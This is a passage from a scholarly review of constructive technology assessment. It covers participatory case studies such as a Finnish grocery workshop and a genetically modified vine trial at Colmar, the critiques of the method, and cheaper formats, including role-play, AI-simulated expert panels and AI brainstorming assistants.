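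By the end, the groups had many more alternatives. Local shops could keep a small stock and let customers order everything else online. A single van could deliver groceries, medicines, post and alcohol and take back used packaging, although Finnish law forbade carrying many of these together. Competing chains could share a warehouse, and teenagers could earn money by ordering food online for older people. Most of these ideas already existed somewhere, but Heiskanen says they were new to most participants.

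Six months later, Heiskanen interviewed seven participants and found that the workshop had made little difference to their daily work. One business representative said that 95 per cent of the ideas were old ones that people had already rejected as infeasible, and that his own company had considered and abandoned another 2 per cent. He thought the other 3 per cent were new. When Heiskanen wrote her article, nobody had put any of the ideas into practice.

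The workshop had its clearest effect on Tradeka, a cooperative chain with many small shops. One of its managers had signed up but could not come, so the organisers sent him their summary. According to Heiskanen, this led the chain to publish a plan it had been holding back, which combined local shops with online ordering. Mergers and foreign competition soon pushed the plan aside. Its publication was nearly a wider solution, since the summary had influenced a company outside the group. But Tradeka already had the plan and might have published it a few months later anyway.

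Heiskanen did not consider the experiment a failure. She thought it had allowed people with opposing views of technology to learn from each other, and developers to treat criticism as useful information instead of an obstacle. On the first evening, one consumer asked whether technical development was humane at all. By the end of the second, the same person was explaining how an online service for local food might help struggling rural areas. A retail manager said afterwards that his company had "tunnel vision" and should perhaps think more broadly about things like organic food and local shops. Another was surprised to hear so many objections to something he had considered harmless.

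Heiskanen also believed that participants had questioned existing demands and rules, for instance by asking why competing chains did not coordinate their deliveries. This fits the definition of second-order learning, and the transcripts are better evidence of it than the general statements about learning in Schot's cases. It is less clear how long the learning lasted. Some participants felt afterwards that they had spent too much time trying to rescue online shopping and too little on fundamental criticism, and Heiskanen suspected that part of the agreement came from the enthusiasm of working together.

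The organisers evaluated their own experiment, with help from a steering group of business, government and campaign representatives. They were unusually frank about its weaknesses. They also recorded the group sessions, so their account does not rely only on memory, and they could show that the discussion changed between the first evening and the second. But they had no similar group that had only read the booklet or held an ordinary debate, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from designing things together.

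### The projects side by side

PRISMA involved the fewest outsiders and spread the furthest, while the Finnish workshop had a very mixed group and almost no visible effect. This doesn't establish that broad participation limits a project's reach, because the projects also differed in time and resources. PRISMA lasted about three years, had university staff working inside firms and offered many of those firms a way to save money, whereas the Finnish participants had two evenings and a summary report. The harbour debate had a year and a government decision to influence, but still produced mainly proposals and further studies.

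| | PRISMA | Novel protein foods | Rotterdam harbour | Finnish groceries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design beyond small adjustments | Little | In research, with no launch clearly due to the project | New transport ideas, but no report that anyone built them | Ideas only |
| Use in other cases | Extensive, in the Netherlands and abroad | Some, mainly in research | Intended, but no later use reported | One chain published an existing plan |
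| Institutions or policy | Ministries and provinces moved towards prevention | New research programmes; ministry support faded | A trial of open planning | None visible |
| Second-order learning | Little | Disputed | Some | Some, possibly brief |
| Evidence of what would have happened otherwise | A control group, but only for later projects | No comparison | Schot's judgement | No comparison |

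## Why results often stay within one project

According to the complaint about reach, constructive technology assessment (CTA) falls short as a method of assessment because most of its remedies hold only in the case where people worked them out. The complaint assumes that an assessment method should produce remedies that hold more widely.

Critics of CTA usually make narrower points than this general argument, which combines complaints that different people have made for different reasons. Floridi and Strait come fairly close to it when they write that CTA does not aim to develop clear options or "end products", but they say so to distinguish CTA from other kinds of technology assessment. Their criticisms concern cost, delay, secrecy and weak foresight. Heiskanen concluded from her grocery workshop that making supporters and critics of a technology work together does not necessarily change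 anything outside the workshop, but she still recommended the approach.

Whether a method should be expected to produce widely useful solutions depends partly on who pays for it. A port authority that spends a year discussing one harbour may be satisfied with a better harbour, but a ministry that pays an analyst to spend months in an industry can reasonably expect results that also help firms that never attended a workshop. CTA's founders can hardly reject this standard, since their overall aim concerns society and not just the participants. The argument is roughly right about the protein, harbour and grocery projects, but wrong about PRISMA, which spread widely although it did little to broaden design.

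### Nobody to take the next step

Heiskanen hoped that some of her participants, or the Finnish environment ministry, would carry on the work after the two evenings, but nobody did. The participants all had other jobs, and each represented only a small fraction of retailers, consumers or campaigners. She decided afterwards that the organisers should have put more effort into building a "durable interest coalition", meaning a group with its own reasons to keep going.

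She explains the difference in evolutionary terms. Her workshop concentrated on variation, which means producing new ideas, and did little about selection and retention, in which people choose among the ideas and sustain the chosen ones. She thinks projects that worked on selection and retention had more effect. She mentions the Dutch protein project and a group of Finnish projects on "societal embedding", whose organisers worked with companies and users for longer and adapted particular technologies to their needs.

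A coalition would not have solved every problem. By 2002, after the internet boom collapsed, several online grocers had closed and others had put their plans on hold. A participant from Ekoportti, which sold local and organic food online, was surprised to hear people suggest services that the company already offered but had no money left to improve or advertise. There was also little public pressure to save corner shops, and it tended to be local, while the large chains planned nationally and competed on price.

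The lack of a continuing institution therefore explains well why some ideas get lost, but it is a weaker explanation for ideas that nobody can afford. An institution can also lose interest, as the Dutch environment ministry did in meat substitutes.

### Too early and too late

CTA mainly influences the early stages of development. Its practitioners accept that this is a bias, because investors, retailers, regulators and users keep shaping a technology long after it leaves the laboratory. If a workshop persuades researchers to choose a coating that is easy to recycle, a manufacturer who licenses the invention five years later may never have heard of the workshop and can replace the coating with a cheaper one.

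Outsiders may also find it hard to get involved early enough. Philip Vergragt and Groenewegen made this point in 1989, drawing on research into a company's development of a very strong synthetic fibre. At first, the project's supporters were all inside the company, and their network stabilised the research and protected it from competitors. The company then made links with outside organisations. Finally, it took its investment decisions and tied the project to outside institutions, which put the project past the point of no return. Environmental groups became involved only in this last phase. Vergragt and Groenewegen concluded that there was practically no room for CTA.

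In *TA als theoriegeleitete Interventionsstrategie*, a German report on the approach, Hack (1995) objects that they mistake an empirical problem for a fault in the concept. The objection seems fair. The fibre project shows what a company does when nobody makes it invite outsiders, and CTA exists to change that behaviour. But a CTA organiser still has to persuade the company to let outsiders in, and a company with a promising fibre has few reasons to agree.

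### Power and secrecy

Vergragt and Groenewegen also thought that CTA's advocates underestimated conflicts of interest. They argued that the advocates treated companies and their critics like rivals in a game, who disagree but can both go on playing. But where large industrial interests are involved, one side may be able to get what it wants only if the other loses.

They expected three practical difficulties. Outsiders have to make themselves indispensable to a large company before it will let them take part. Companies control the information, so a trade union may struggle to find out about a health risk. Even when information is available, engineers have organised it around the technology, whereas a regulator needs it organised around a problem such as water pollution. Their own study of new plastics, ceramics and alloys ran into the second difficulty, because the most important information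 stayed inside the companies. They concluded that assessors would keep running into industrial secrecy unless government gave CTA a legal framework.

Hack agrees with much of this, and says that CTA neglects power in its theory while taking it very seriously in practice. He traces the neglect to the sociology on which CTA draws, which explains technology by what people do and negotiate. This makes it easy to overlook constraints that the participants did not negotiate, such as a company's control of a market. He still thinks CTA gives a much more precise account than its rivals of how people pursue their intentions in developing a technology, but considers it poorly equipped to analyse unintended consequences.

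Later practice addressed part of the criticism. From a diagnosis like te Kulve's of the food packaging sector, an organiser can at least learn why a solution might fail to spread. But retailers can still refuse a solution they have no reason to accept.

### Whose concerns survive the discussion

People who do take part may still have little effect on the result. Genus and Coles (2005), in *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment*, review the CTA literature and distinguish structural limits on broadening a debate from limits in people's culture, outlook and understanding. They are particularly interested in rhetorical skill. A citizen who cannot phrase a worry the way engineers expect may contribute less than one who can, even if both have an equal right to speak.

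Like Genus in his 2006 article, they propose treating an assessment as a discourse, and they draw on the debate between Jürgen Habermas and Michel Foucault. Habermas asked what conditions would let people reach agreement through the better argument, free from coercion. Foucault doubted that anyone could neatly separate argument from power, since power influences what counts as knowledge. An organiser who follows Habermas will try to make the discussion fairer, while one who follows Foucault will also ask why certain statements sound like expertise and others like mere feeling.

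Genus and Coles reviewed other people's work and did not measure how much rhetorical skill matters. The Finnish transcripts provide a small test of this. Heiskanen's team analysed five of the ten group sessions and counted how often each kind of participant commented. Company representatives and experts spoke somewhat more, but consumers and campaigners also spoke quite often. The team then compared the topics people raised at the start with the groups' conclusions. Some critical points had disappeared, some were largely unchanged, and others had become part of new designs.

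The consumers and campaigners spoke often, but this did not guarantee that their criticisms would be kept. This could limit a project's reach. If many people outside the project share the dropped objections, the participants will leave with a solution that suits them and meet the same objections again later.

### Values that nobody states

Armin Grunwald wrote in 1999 that technology assessment could seem to suffer from "normative deficits", because its practitioners judge technologies without examining the basis of their judgements. *Making the invisible visible* revises this criticism, arguing that assessments are full of values but lack reflection on them. In some CTA workshops, start-up firms and regulation dominated the discussion. Exercises with lay people did reach questions about what makes a good life, but the answers rarely became plans for action. Developers also tend to set aside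 concerns that are hard to measure, such as whether a food is natural.

The article distinguishes between whether people accept a technology and whether it is acceptable, which is a question about reasons. This distinction helps explain why results from one project are often hard to apply elsewhere. Suppose thirty people in Helsinki approve of a grocery delivery service. A retailer in Lyon learns very little from their approval alone. If the retailer knows they approved because the service would keep village shops open, it can ask whether its own customers have village shops and want to keep them.

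The article recommends that practitioners examine their own ideal of a good decision, show how participants negotiate the terms of a discussion, and let them debate its rules and biases. These sensible steps would make results easier to reuse, but they would not make other people share the values behind those results. The article also leaves open how policy makers should act when a report sets out several conflicting positions.

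### Outside the laboratory

Flipse and Puylaert (2017) mention another limitation in *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue*. Citing Berloznik and Van Langenhove, they write that CTA seems to have remained an activity "outside the lab". If so, researchers could attend a workshop, agree with much of it and go back to the same experiments. Several later methods tried to bring social questions into researchers' daily work, in one case by embedding a scholar in the laboratory.

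This plausibly explains why a workshop has little effect on research, but it does not explain well why results stay local. A scholar who works with one laboratory may change its decisions without affecting any other. Flipse and Puylaert point out that this method also gives other interested groups no direct say. The description also does not fit every case, since PRISMA's researchers worked inside factories and NanoNed's analysts visited laboratories for years.

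### The vines at Colmar

A French experiment with genetically modified vines avoided several of these problems. Grapevine fanleaf virus, which often kills the plants, spreads through tiny soil worms called nematodes. Growers fumigated the soil until regulators banned the chemicals because of their environmental effects. Researchers at INRA, the French national institute for agricultural research, therefore modified rootstocks to resist the virus. They could graft an ordinary wine variety on top, so the grapes would come from an unmodified plant.

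INRA and its partners planted a trial in Champagne in 1996, and early results suggested that the rootstocks delayed infection by at least three years. In 1999 the satirical newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* ran a story about genetically modified bubbles in champagne. The partners withdrew, and the trial ended. According to *Debating on scientific and technical choices*, controversies like this led INRA to let people with an interest in its research discuss its programmes, and it tried this with its vine research in 2001.

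The project began with interactive technology assessment, a relative of CTA in which a small group, usually of 12 to 14 people, discusses a subject and writes a report for decision makers. The group suggested that a local committee follow any new trial. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes what happened next from inside the project. The committee first met in Colmar, Alsace, in 2003. Its members included winegrowers, consumers, a farmers' union, a conservation society, a neighbour of the site, officials and the researcher in charge.

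At the first meeting, a winegrower asked whether a nematode that bored into a modified root could pick up a gene and spread it. The researcher replied that the question made no scientific sense. The president of the Colmar centre, who was chairing, then said the committee would listen to everything and try to design research that could answer its members' questions. The trial's builders buried a porous membrane under the plot to contain the nematodes, and researchers developed a way to analyse the viruses carried by a single nematode.

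The committee also had the flower heads removed from all 1,588 plants, although only 70 had modified rootstocks, because visitors who saw flowers would think of genes spreading. It chose Pinot Meunier, a variety that nobody grows in Alsace and whose downy leaves look white in the sun. These choices made it harder for INRA to build on the Champagne results, but they mattered to people who cared about the image of the region's wine.

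Growers refused to have the trial within the official Alsace vineyards, so INRA planted it at its own centre in September 2005. Because the centre's soil was free of the virus, one grower had to supply infected soil and admit that their vineyard had the disease. French wine rules required the replacement soil to come from the same appellation, so the committee also needed a second grower.

The work also led the committee to begin research in 2009 on controlling the virus without modified vines, by leaving land fallow and using organic methods. Organic winegrowers, who had been among the firmest in denying that the disease was a serious problem, asked to join. Preliminary results suggested that some plants they had long used against the disease helped the nematodes or the virus to spread. If this is confirmed, it could be useful to growers who reject genetic modification, which makes it a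 better candidate for a wider solution than the rootstocks.

In August 2010, opponents of genetically modified organisms destroyed the trial.

The committee had been meeting for seven years, so lack of continuity cannot explain this. It worked on the institute's own land, and a question from someone outside the laboratory had led to a change in the experiment. But the committee's agreement did not bind people who had not taken part. Futuribles, a French organisation that studies the future, says people rejected the technology for what it symbolised. A membrane that may reassure someone worried about nematodes does not address an objection to modified vines themselves.

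A wider membership might not have saved the trial either. INRA's management had asked the committee to discuss the trial's protocol, so the committee started from the assumption that there would be a trial. People who opposed any trial had little reason to spend years improving this one.

Marris and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Technology Assessment in the Real World*, had already studied the 2001 exercise with this problem in mind. They object that researchers usually analyse participatory assessments as if they took place in a social and political vacuum. In their view, the exercise and the outside world influence each other, and an assessment is one more arena in which people fight out a controversy. The destruction two years after their paper fits this view well. It also suggests that organisers should be modest about what they promise sponsors, since people in one arena can undo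 what others agreed in another.

### Judging a process by its results

Defenders of CTA can reply that its purpose is not to deliver finished options. Floridi and Strait's own definition supports them, since it describes a way of helping to develop technologies whose effects nobody can know objectively in advance. Critics should therefore judge CTA by more than the number of products it yields. But if neither the design nor the process behind it affects anyone outside the project, CTA has done little for its overall aim of a better society. At Colmar, whether INRA set up similar committees for later research would therefore matter more than what happened to the 70 plants.

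Another reply is that increased reflexivity is a result in itself. In Colmar, for example, a research institute took up a question that one of its scientists had just dismissed. More broadly, the European Commission adopted a code of conduct for responsible nanotechnology research in 2008, and developers increasingly have to think about social effects. CTA projects were part of that change, though probably not its main cause.

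Reflexivity also needs a test, because otherwise any exercise attended by thoughtful people would count as a success. Heiskanen reports that six months after the Finnish workshop, the new ideas were at best "simmering on the back plate". Participants may well have understood the issues better, but a more demanding evaluator would look for a decision that someone made differently and a procedure that outlasted the people who introduced it.

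Practitioners also reply that even if better technology appeared, nobody could credit it to one CTA exercise, because too many other people and events would have contributed. This is true, and it makes the recorded results look more local than they may be. Lemaire and colleagues can trace the membrane at Colmar to a question one winegrower asked at one meeting. If France had later changed its policy on field trials, an evaluator would have had to separate the committee's influence from that of newspapers, campaigners, elections and European law. Short follow-up periods add to the distortion. Van Merkerk interviewed his participants after two months and Heiskanen after six months, when few ideas would have had time to reach another company.

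But if defenders argue that there are too many causes for a failure to improve technology to count against CTA, they cannot count an improvement in its favour. They would do better to name a smaller effect in advance and check for it later. INRA, for instance, could have said in 2003 that it would let a local committee redesign its next two controversial trials, and an outside evaluator could have checked ten years later whether it had.

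## Shorter and reusable formats

In a full CTA exercise, an analyst spends months studying a field, writes scenarios, runs a workshop and interviews people afterwards. Organisers with less time or money can shorten or drop some of these steps, or reuse work from an earlier case. Researchers have developed formats that do each of these things, though most had another purpose in mind, such as training engineers or curbing speculation. The choice of format matters because a workshop without months of fieldwork still brings people together, while a computer-simulated panel can run without any human participants.

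### The Guidance Ethics Approach

Peter-Paul Verbeek and Daniël Tijink published the Guidance Ethics Approach in 2020. It fits an assessment into a single workshop with three stages. First, the project leaders describe the technology and the setting where people will use it, and the participants question them. The participants then list everyone the technology involves or affects, the benefits and harms they expect, and the values at stake. Finally, they propose options for action on the technology's design, its environment (such as buildings and policies), and what users can do. The moderators bring out differences of opinion without pressing for consensus.

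The project leaders' presentation replaces the fieldwork and the scenarios. This removes the most laborious part of a CTA exercise, but participants then learn about the technology from the people building it. Because the approach is meant to guide a technology's development, participants are more likely to discuss how to build it than whether to build it.

*The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on two such workshops in LEAPfROG, a Dutch project that aims to make medicines safer for people with several chronic diseases. The project focuses mainly on kidney injury that drugs cause in patients who already have kidney disease. Its developers want to train AI on electronic health records, which doctors keep to treat patients, not for research.

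Each workshop lasted three hours. The first had 17 participants and dealt with the reuse of health records. The second had 13 and dealt with one specific model, meant to help doctors judge whether a drug had caused a patient's kidney injury. Nine of the 26 participants across both workshops were specialists in medical informatics or AI. The others included three ethicists, two patients, two representatives of a kidney patients' association, two pharmacists, two data protection officers, a kidney specialist and a general practitioner.

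To protect privacy, the participants proposed secure research environments, data without patients' names, and a right for the organisations supplying the data to audit how researchers use it. They also considered letting patients decide which parts of their records researchers could use, but some worried that repeated requests for consent would be a burden, especially when the research offered the patient no clear benefit. Participants also proposed that patients, doctors, researchers and data managers agree on why they were reusing records and what doctors should write down. They suggested linking the model's results to clinical guidelines and scientific literature.

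Some of the most useful contributions were practical details. The general practitioner said that recording side effects could take up to 30 minutes, and a patient said that her own doctor still preferred pen and paper. Participants also explained that a doctor treating sepsis may knowingly risk kidney injury because the antibiotic could save the patient's life. They added that doctors may write little about well-known side effects. A developer who didn't know this could easily misread a gap in the records.

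It is harder to tell how much the workshops added overall. Maris and colleagues also reviewed 25 publications and list 16 recommendations from the two sources combined. Ten drew at least partly on the workshops, but only one, that AI should help clinicians learn and not erode their expertise, came from a workshop alone. The themes of the second workshop matched those in the literature, but some agreement was to be expected because the organisers had presented their preliminary literature findings there. Maris and colleagues acknowledge that patients and people with legal expertise were underrepresented, and they did not evaluate whether any of the proposed measures worked.

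The two workshops took 90 hours of participants' time, not counting travel or reading. The organisers also spent time on recruitment, the literature review and the reports. They chose the approach to give the project structured moments for ethical reflection, and do not present it as a way to reduce the time CTA takes. Their study shows that a mixed group can produce specific options in an afternoon, but not that developers will act on them.

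### Designing by Debate

An organiser can also put a lot of time into one case so that the next takes less. In *Designing-by-Debate*, Ausloos, Heyman and colleagues (2018) proposed a format of this kind for data-intensive research. It combines elements of CTA with a participatory method of developing policy.

Floridi and Strait describe a cycle of four steps. The organisers first collect the existing rules and solutions that bear on the problem. They then look for people who should take part but whom researchers often forget or ignore. In the third step, these people and the other stakeholders debate the problem in intensive face-to-face sessions, with further discussion online. Finally, the organisers check and combine the results. The full cycle is slow, and Floridi and Strait call it "resource-intensive".

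A full cycle saves time later, because the organisers can reuse its results in a similar case or where another full cycle is not feasible. They keep decision trees that record how participants reached a solution, a list of stakeholders to consult regularly, and practical guidelines. Suppose a hospital has completed a cycle on the use of patient records in kidney research. The decision tree might start with the question of whether the researchers could manage without free-text notes, which often contain personal details, and then list what the participants required if they could not. A team studying heart drugs could work through the same questions in a morning.

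A decision tree is more useful than a bare recommendation because it preserves some of the reasoning, so the heart team can see where its own case differs. But the tree only has branches for questions raised the first time. If the heart researchers want to add data from patients' watches, the tree may not cover this. Reusing the list of stakeholders carries a similar risk, because it makes it easy to invite the same people again. The second step of the cycle is meant to find people everyone has missed, so it is worth repeating at least that step each time.

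Floridi and Strait criticise CTA for its cost and delay, and they see Designing by Debate as a promising response because it could streamline later reviews. They give no example of an organisation that reused the materials and measured the savings. The format best suits an organisation that faces many similar decisions, such as a hospital's data office. A start-up with one product would pay for the full cycle and might never use the decision tree.

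### Theatrical Technology Assessment

Engineering students at the University of Twente, where Klaasjan Visscher teaches, often planned to get a new technology accepted by lobbying and by explaining its benefits better. A CTA workshop might have changed their minds, but *Theatrical Technology Assessment* (Visscher, 2020) describes such workshops as "costly and labor-intensive events", each tailored to one technology and one set of participants. Teachers needed something they could repeat. Cost was therefore an explicit reason for developing the theatrical format, although Visscher had classrooms in mind, not companies or ministries.

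In Theatrical Technology Assessment, students play the stakeholders. One group researches a technology and writes a role for each player, describing the stakeholder's goals, dilemmas, and what irritates or excites them. Students from another group then act out a stakeholder meeting while the first group watches. The players follow a basic rule of improvised theatre by accepting whatever another player has established and building on it. After the first round, the teacher moves the action forward five years and removes the most pressing uncertainties. The players continue, bound by their earlier decisions, and then everyone discusses what happened.

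*Experiencing complex stakeholder dynamics around emerging technologies* (Visscher, 2023) evaluates seven of these role-plays. In spring 2020, 38 first-year students in an interdisciplinary engineering programme performed them by video call. The role-plays covered energy technologies such as nuclear fusion, fuel from algae and solar panels in space. Visscher analysed 379 chat entries and seven group reports.

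Every role-play got stuck at some point, usually because nobody would commit money while the risks were unclear. In the geothermal energy role-play, supporters told worried residents not to panic, which strengthened the opposition. The players eventually agreed on a small pilot in which they would all have a say. A student playing the head of an energy company kept control of the electricity grid by giving several other players some assurance that they would benefit. The student admitted afterwards that this was not very ethical, but was amazed that it worked.

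Students said they had learned a lot, and their examples make this believable. They had experienced waiting games and power struggles like those te Kulve observed in food packaging. But the evidence is what they wrote for a teacher in their own programme, during the exercise or a few days later, with no comparison to students who had only attended lectures. Some still assumed that good information would persuade everyone. Visscher is careful not to claim a lasting change in attitudes.

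The format is clearly repeatable. One group, disappointed that some of its questions had gone unanswered, adjusted the roles and organised a second performance on its own. It is less clear how much labour the format saves. The role-play was part of a semester project that took each student about 250 hours, much of which went into other assignments. The research that an analyst does in CTA still had to be done, and the students did a version of it for course credit. Teachers can use ready-made cases instead, but students then miss what they would have learned by preparing the roles.

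Even when students play their roles well, the exercise is not a technology assessment. A student playing Shell can agree to invest in algae without spending any money, so nobody can infer from this what Shell would do. The players also exaggerate conflicts and emotions, and the teacher can change the circumstances to make the next round more interesting. This is good teaching, but it makes the outcome a poor guide for a ministry. No real residents near a geothermal well asked the student who played them to speak for them. Visscher designed the format to prepare students for their future work, and suggests that real stakeholders might one day watch or join in. By 2023 this was still an idea for further research.

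### Ethics readiness

Organisers can also save effort by not asking questions that nobody can answer yet. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, De Jong (2025) proposes matching the kind of ethical analysis to the technology's maturity. Engineers and funding agencies already measure maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed. It runs from basic research at level 1 to market introduction at level 9. De Jong defines "ethics readiness" as how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny, and expects it to rise with technological readiness.

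The proposal is based on a distinction between two kinds of ethics. Outcomes-oriented ethics examines what a technology may do to people. Meaning-oriented ethics examines the promises and visions around it, including who produces them and whom they are supposed to benefit. Meaning-oriented ethics is possible before the technology is built, because the promises already exist.

| Technology readiness | State of the technology | Suitable ethical analysis |
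|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | An idea or proof of concept | Mainly the promises, and who is making them |
| 4–6 | Prototypes and tests | Both, with growing attention to likely effects |
| 7–9 | Demonstration and use | Mainly the effects of particular applications |

De Jong tries this out on quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of very small particles to compute, communicate or measure. In 2025 she placed quantum computing and communication at levels 1 to 3. At those levels, it is useful to ask why a few wealthy governments and companies are setting the direction. Quantum sensors were much closer to use, so it made sense to examine their effects in detail. Yet she found that the ethical literature covered computers far more than sensors.

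De Jong calls the framework a rule of thumb and allows exceptions when the possible harm is severe. For example, a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Governments are already preparing new encryption, and she thinks this may be reasonable even though nobody knows when such a computer will exist. Anyone who makes an exception should argue for it and have some evidence that the technology is feasible.

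De Jong criticises speculation, as Nordmann did, and does not discuss the resources CTA requires. But her framework could save an organiser a good deal of work. At level 2, an analyst might interview funders and study their promises, and leave detailed scenarios about users until there is a prototype. She mentions an ethical version of CTA among the hybrid methods that may suit the middle levels, and te Kulve and Rip recommended their methods for the same stage.

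Nobody has tested whether assessments timed this way lead to better decisions, and the quantum example only illustrates the reasoning. Another limitation is that the scale measures how well a technology works, not how hard it is to change. A company could sign long-term contracts or build a factory while its product is still at level 5, and an organiser who waited for level 7 before looking closely at the effects would then be too late. It would therefore be sensible to check for such commitments as well as for prototypes.

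### A panel of simulated experts

Replacing the experts with a language model would save the most time. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all the participants in a series of workshops on Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

In the first workshop, the model played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross told it to make the experts argue and not agree too quickly. The simulated panel settled on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and gave each three possible states, such as low, medium and high. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of another, from −3 to +3.

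These scores are the input for cross-impact balance analysis, an established method of finding scenarios whose parts fit together. For each possible state of a factor, the analyst adds up the scores it receives from the current states of all the other factors. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state. Suppose strict climate policy adds 2 points to rapid growth of renewable energy and low public acceptance subtracts 1, for a total of 1. If moderate growth scores 0 and slow growth scores −1, a scenario that combines strict policy and low acceptance with moderate growth is inconsistent.

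Fifteen factors with three states each allow more than 14 million combinations, far too many for a group to discuss. Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps and varied the scores at random to see which results held up. In a second workshop, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers, labour unions and environmental groups, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. In a third workshop, the model played three modelling specialists, who turned the chosen pathway into figures such as carbon prices.

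The selected pathway reaches net-zero emissions with little hydrogen and a late tightening of climate policy. In the discussion that led to it, the industry character at first wanted the electricity grid to expand quickly, while the civil society character gave more weight to public acceptance and land use. They reached a compromise. Anyone can look up the stated reason for a particular score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible with a human workshop.

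Ross and Ross write that their method can produce a new set of scenarios "in days instead of months", at almost no extra cost for each further run. They compare it with conventional scenario building, which they consider slow and expensive, not with CTA. Still, the savings would apply to the steps that take a CTA analyst longest. The model diagnosed dependencies, wrote scenarios, and took the place of the people at the workshop.

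The scenarios could well be useful as first drafts. An analyst could generate several in a week and find out which assumptions matter most. The choice of pathway deserves less trust, because Ross and Ross set up the stakeholder workshop to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so the outcome partly reflects their instructions. They also had no human panel on the same question to compare it with. They warn that a consistent scenario can still make an implausible story, and recommend that people check or refine the storyline if it is meant to support a decision. Their method allows experts to step in at any stage, although the German example ran without them.

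### AI assistance for human teams

A more modest option is to keep the human participants and give them an AI assistant. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied this with teams trying to foresee the effects of AI products. They developed an assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then tested it with 54 people in ten more workshops of 105 minutes each.

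Some teams discussed a companion chatbot, and others a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. They listed benefits and risks, sorted them, and suggested remedies. Some teams started with the product and traced its increasingly distant consequences, while others imagined what a particular user would see, think and feel. Half the teams had the assistant. Experts in law or AI engineering then rated the ideas.

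For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 242 ideas, against 163 from teams without it. Their ideas scored higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, but not on the two measures of creativity. For the kidney system, they produced 138 ideas against 98, an increase of 41 per cent. (The article's text gives 22 per cent, which fits only the benefits.) The quality of these ideas improved in only a few respects, such as the effectiveness of the remedies. Govers and colleagues suggest that the assistant helps most when a team knows enough about a subject to build on its suggestions. Few people know how hospitals allocate kidneys, whereas everybody has some notion of what a companion is.

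The teams did not want the assistant to offer ideas unprompted. An early version made suggestions every few minutes, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version waited until somebody asked. Teams used it mainly when they were stuck or running out of time, and they liked having it group their notes. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the assistant. However, people became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure, which is a concern for a format whose main attraction is speed. People also more often identified social and long-term risks, whereas the assistant's were mostly about what the model could do.

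The comparison is small. Ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and assistance, so each combination had one team, and an unusually lively group could have affected the results. The raters judged ideas on paper, and nobody knows whether the better-rated ones would prevent more harm.

One result could count against the assistant. Teams that used it to assess the chatbot felt less anxious and more in control, and were more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues treat this as an improvement. It may be one if the teams had found good remedies, but a smooth assessment alone should not make people fond of the product they are assessing.

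Govers and colleagues studied whether AI improves a team's assessment and at what point to bring it in. They did not study the resources CTA requires either. For a CTA organiser, the assistant would shorten the part of an afternoon spent generating and sorting ideas, but not the months of preparation. The participants were students, researchers and company employees whom the organisers asked to think like developers. The study did not include kidney patients or transplant surgeons speaking from their own position.

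### When the people with a stake do not meet

Some of what stakeholders know is not written down anywhere. A language model could have repeated the point that record-keeping burdens doctors, because it was already in the literature that Maris and colleagues reviewed. But the half-hour figure for recording side effects came from a doctor who has to find the time. A student or a model probably could not have guessed that the supplier in te Kulve's drug delivery workshop was thinking about his sales forecast. Students and models are at the greatest disadvantage in secretive industries such as food packaging, where public documents contain little about firms' plans.

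Real participants also withhold information or stay away, as the large pharmaceutical companies did. A simulation might have predicted those companies' views as well as the other participants guessed them. But an organiser might then record the prediction as a company's actual view and stop trying to reach anyone who works there.

Simulated stakeholders also cannot act after the exercise ends. The civil society character in the German exercise accepted a compromise, but that did not commit any real environmental group, which could still challenge a power line in court. Meetings between real people can have unplanned consequences, as they did for a few of van Merkerk's participants, although Colmar is a reason not to expect too much from them.

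People can also object to how others describe them. Maris and colleagues let participants request changes to the workshop reports before publication, so a patient who felt misrepresented could say so. When the patients are simulated, a real patient would have to read the transcript to object, and few will read 250,000 words. This matters most for groups that are hard to recruit. Patients were underrepresented in the Dutch workshops, and organisers might be tempted to make up the numbers with simulated patients and call the panel balanced.

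Organisers could still use the quicker formats before a meeting. Students or a language model could play the participants in a rehearsal, as van Merkerk's colleagues did. A model could draft the scenarios, and a decision tree from an earlier case could show which questions people had already settled and why. The organiser could then ask a busy clinician for one hour, instead of a whole afternoon, to discuss the point still in dispute. An hour is easier to find, though the clinician might still refuse.

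An organiser could also find out what a simulation misses by running a simulated panel on a question, holding a workshop with real stakeholders on the same question a week later, and comparing the objections. If the two lists were nearly the same, the case for meeting would rest on commitment and legitimacy rather than information. Neither of the 2026 AI studies made this comparison.

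## Versions for health care, sustainability and research policy

Shorter formats make an assessment less demanding, but they do not give anyone a reason to use the results. Researchers in several fields have tried to create that reason by attaching constructive technology assessment (CTA) to organisations' existing work, such as introducing a medical test, measuring a product's environmental effects or funding science. Heiskanen's grocery workshop had no such connection, and nobody took its ideas further. But a connection helps only if decision-makers are willing and allowed to use the assessment's findings.

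### A gene test for breast cancer

In health technology assessment (HTA), analysts examine whether a treatment or test works and is worth its cost, and governments and insurers use the findings to decide what to pay for. HTA has its own version of the Collingridge dilemma, called Buxton's law, which holds that an assessment always seems premature until it is too late. Analysts who assess a new test early have too few patients to study, but if they wait, patients may go without something useful.

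The Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam has used CTA since 2004. Retèl's *Constructive Technology Assessment of Gene Expression Profiling for Breast Cancer* describes CTA as a complement to HTA, used while hospitals introduce a technology in a controlled way. The researchers collect clinical and economic evidence, as in any HTA. They also study how patients react, how hospitals have to reorganise their work, and what ethical and legal problems come up, and they write scenarios of how the technology might spread.

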